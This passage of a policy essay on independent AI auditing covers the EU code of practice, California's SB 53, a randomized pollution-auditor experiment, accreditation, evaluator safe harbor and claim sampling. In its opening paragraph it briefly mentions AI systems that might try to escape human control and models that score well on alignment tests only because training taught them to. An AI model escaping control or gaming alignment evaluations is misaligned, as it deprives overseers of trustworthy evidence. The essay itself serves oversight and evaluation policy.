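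Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing AI audits before the science can support them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could verify. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. Auditors asked to certify that a model is safe have no equivalent of the shared accounting rules that financial auditors use to check companies' accounts.

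Auditors can still do useful work before the science is settled, if they stick to checking facts. They can check whether monitoring covered every internal model, whether staff reported incidents, and whether the tests in a published report took place as described. Even the prospect of such checks can help. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents and found three. Only when it was collecting files to share with METR did it discover that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

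### European and state rules

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the Accord. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company that can't find an evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

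The second exception is realistic, because a strict duty might lead companies to hire unqualified testers. But it could become routine if evaluators remain scarce. The developer appoints the evaluator, and the code sets out no public system for assigning one.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

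If Congress passes either bill that relies on independent verification organizations, the government will have to decide which ones qualify, who pays them, and who checks their work.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The best evidence on outside evaluators comes from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year randomized experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

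The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen half of the plants, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show which of them accounted for most of the effect.

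Public payment of auditors would be easy to copy in AI. A levy of $5 million a year on each of the six Accord companies could fund a pool of $30 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organizations can assess advanced AI, and they have different specialties, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke with the same instruments. A public body could at least approve a company's choice of auditor and prevent the company from dismissing an auditor without explanation.

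Pollution also has a true level that a second engineer can measure. The experiment gives stronger support to public payment for checking whether a filter ran than to public payment for judging whether a model is aligned.

### Accreditation

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) proposed an oversight board to accredit AI auditors. Accreditation would help agencies that can't tell good evaluators from bad ones, a problem that contributed to New York City's trouble with hiring tools.

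Official recognition of an evaluator isn't enough, as a case from product safety shows. TÜV Rheinland, an officially recognized certifier, approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP for more than a decade. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from inspectors, who normally announced their visits. The EU later required unannounced inspections. Evaluators embedded at AI developers have an advantage here because they are already on site.

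Accrediting AI evaluators too early is also risky. If Cotra is right about the science, a list of approved methods would soon be out of date, and its requirements might keep out the small groups that invent better methods. For now, a board could accredit evaluators on things it can judge, such as security, conflicts of interest and technical skill, without prescribing their methods.

### Access and the right to publish

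Evaluators also need protection from the companies they study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. The EU code similarly protects outside evaluators to whom signatories give access.

Publication rights matter more for evaluators who work inside a company. Under the terms of the October review, Anthropic could have suppressed a finding without the public knowing that a review existed. The November terms, which let METR disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, are much better and put little burden on the company. A regulator could also require evaluators to give it the unredacted version. It would then need staff cleared to read that version and systems secure enough to store it, which many agencies don't have.

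### Checking a sample of the audits

The most experience with outside evaluators comes from financial auditing. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that in about 46 percent of the audits it examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board tends to choose riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, these were licensed professionals working to detailed standards, and AI auditors have no reason to expect a better record. The board is expensive, with a budget of about $400 million in 2025, though it covers thousands of companies.

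With only six companies, a government can't usefully sample whole audits, because rechecking one in five would mean about one a year. The government could instead check a few claims from every audit. Suppose an audit contains 50 factual claims, such as "this filter ran on all internal traffic", and five of them are false. An agency that picks 10 at random and traces each to the original records has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. This requires access to logs and someone who can read them, but not a team that could have done the whole audit.
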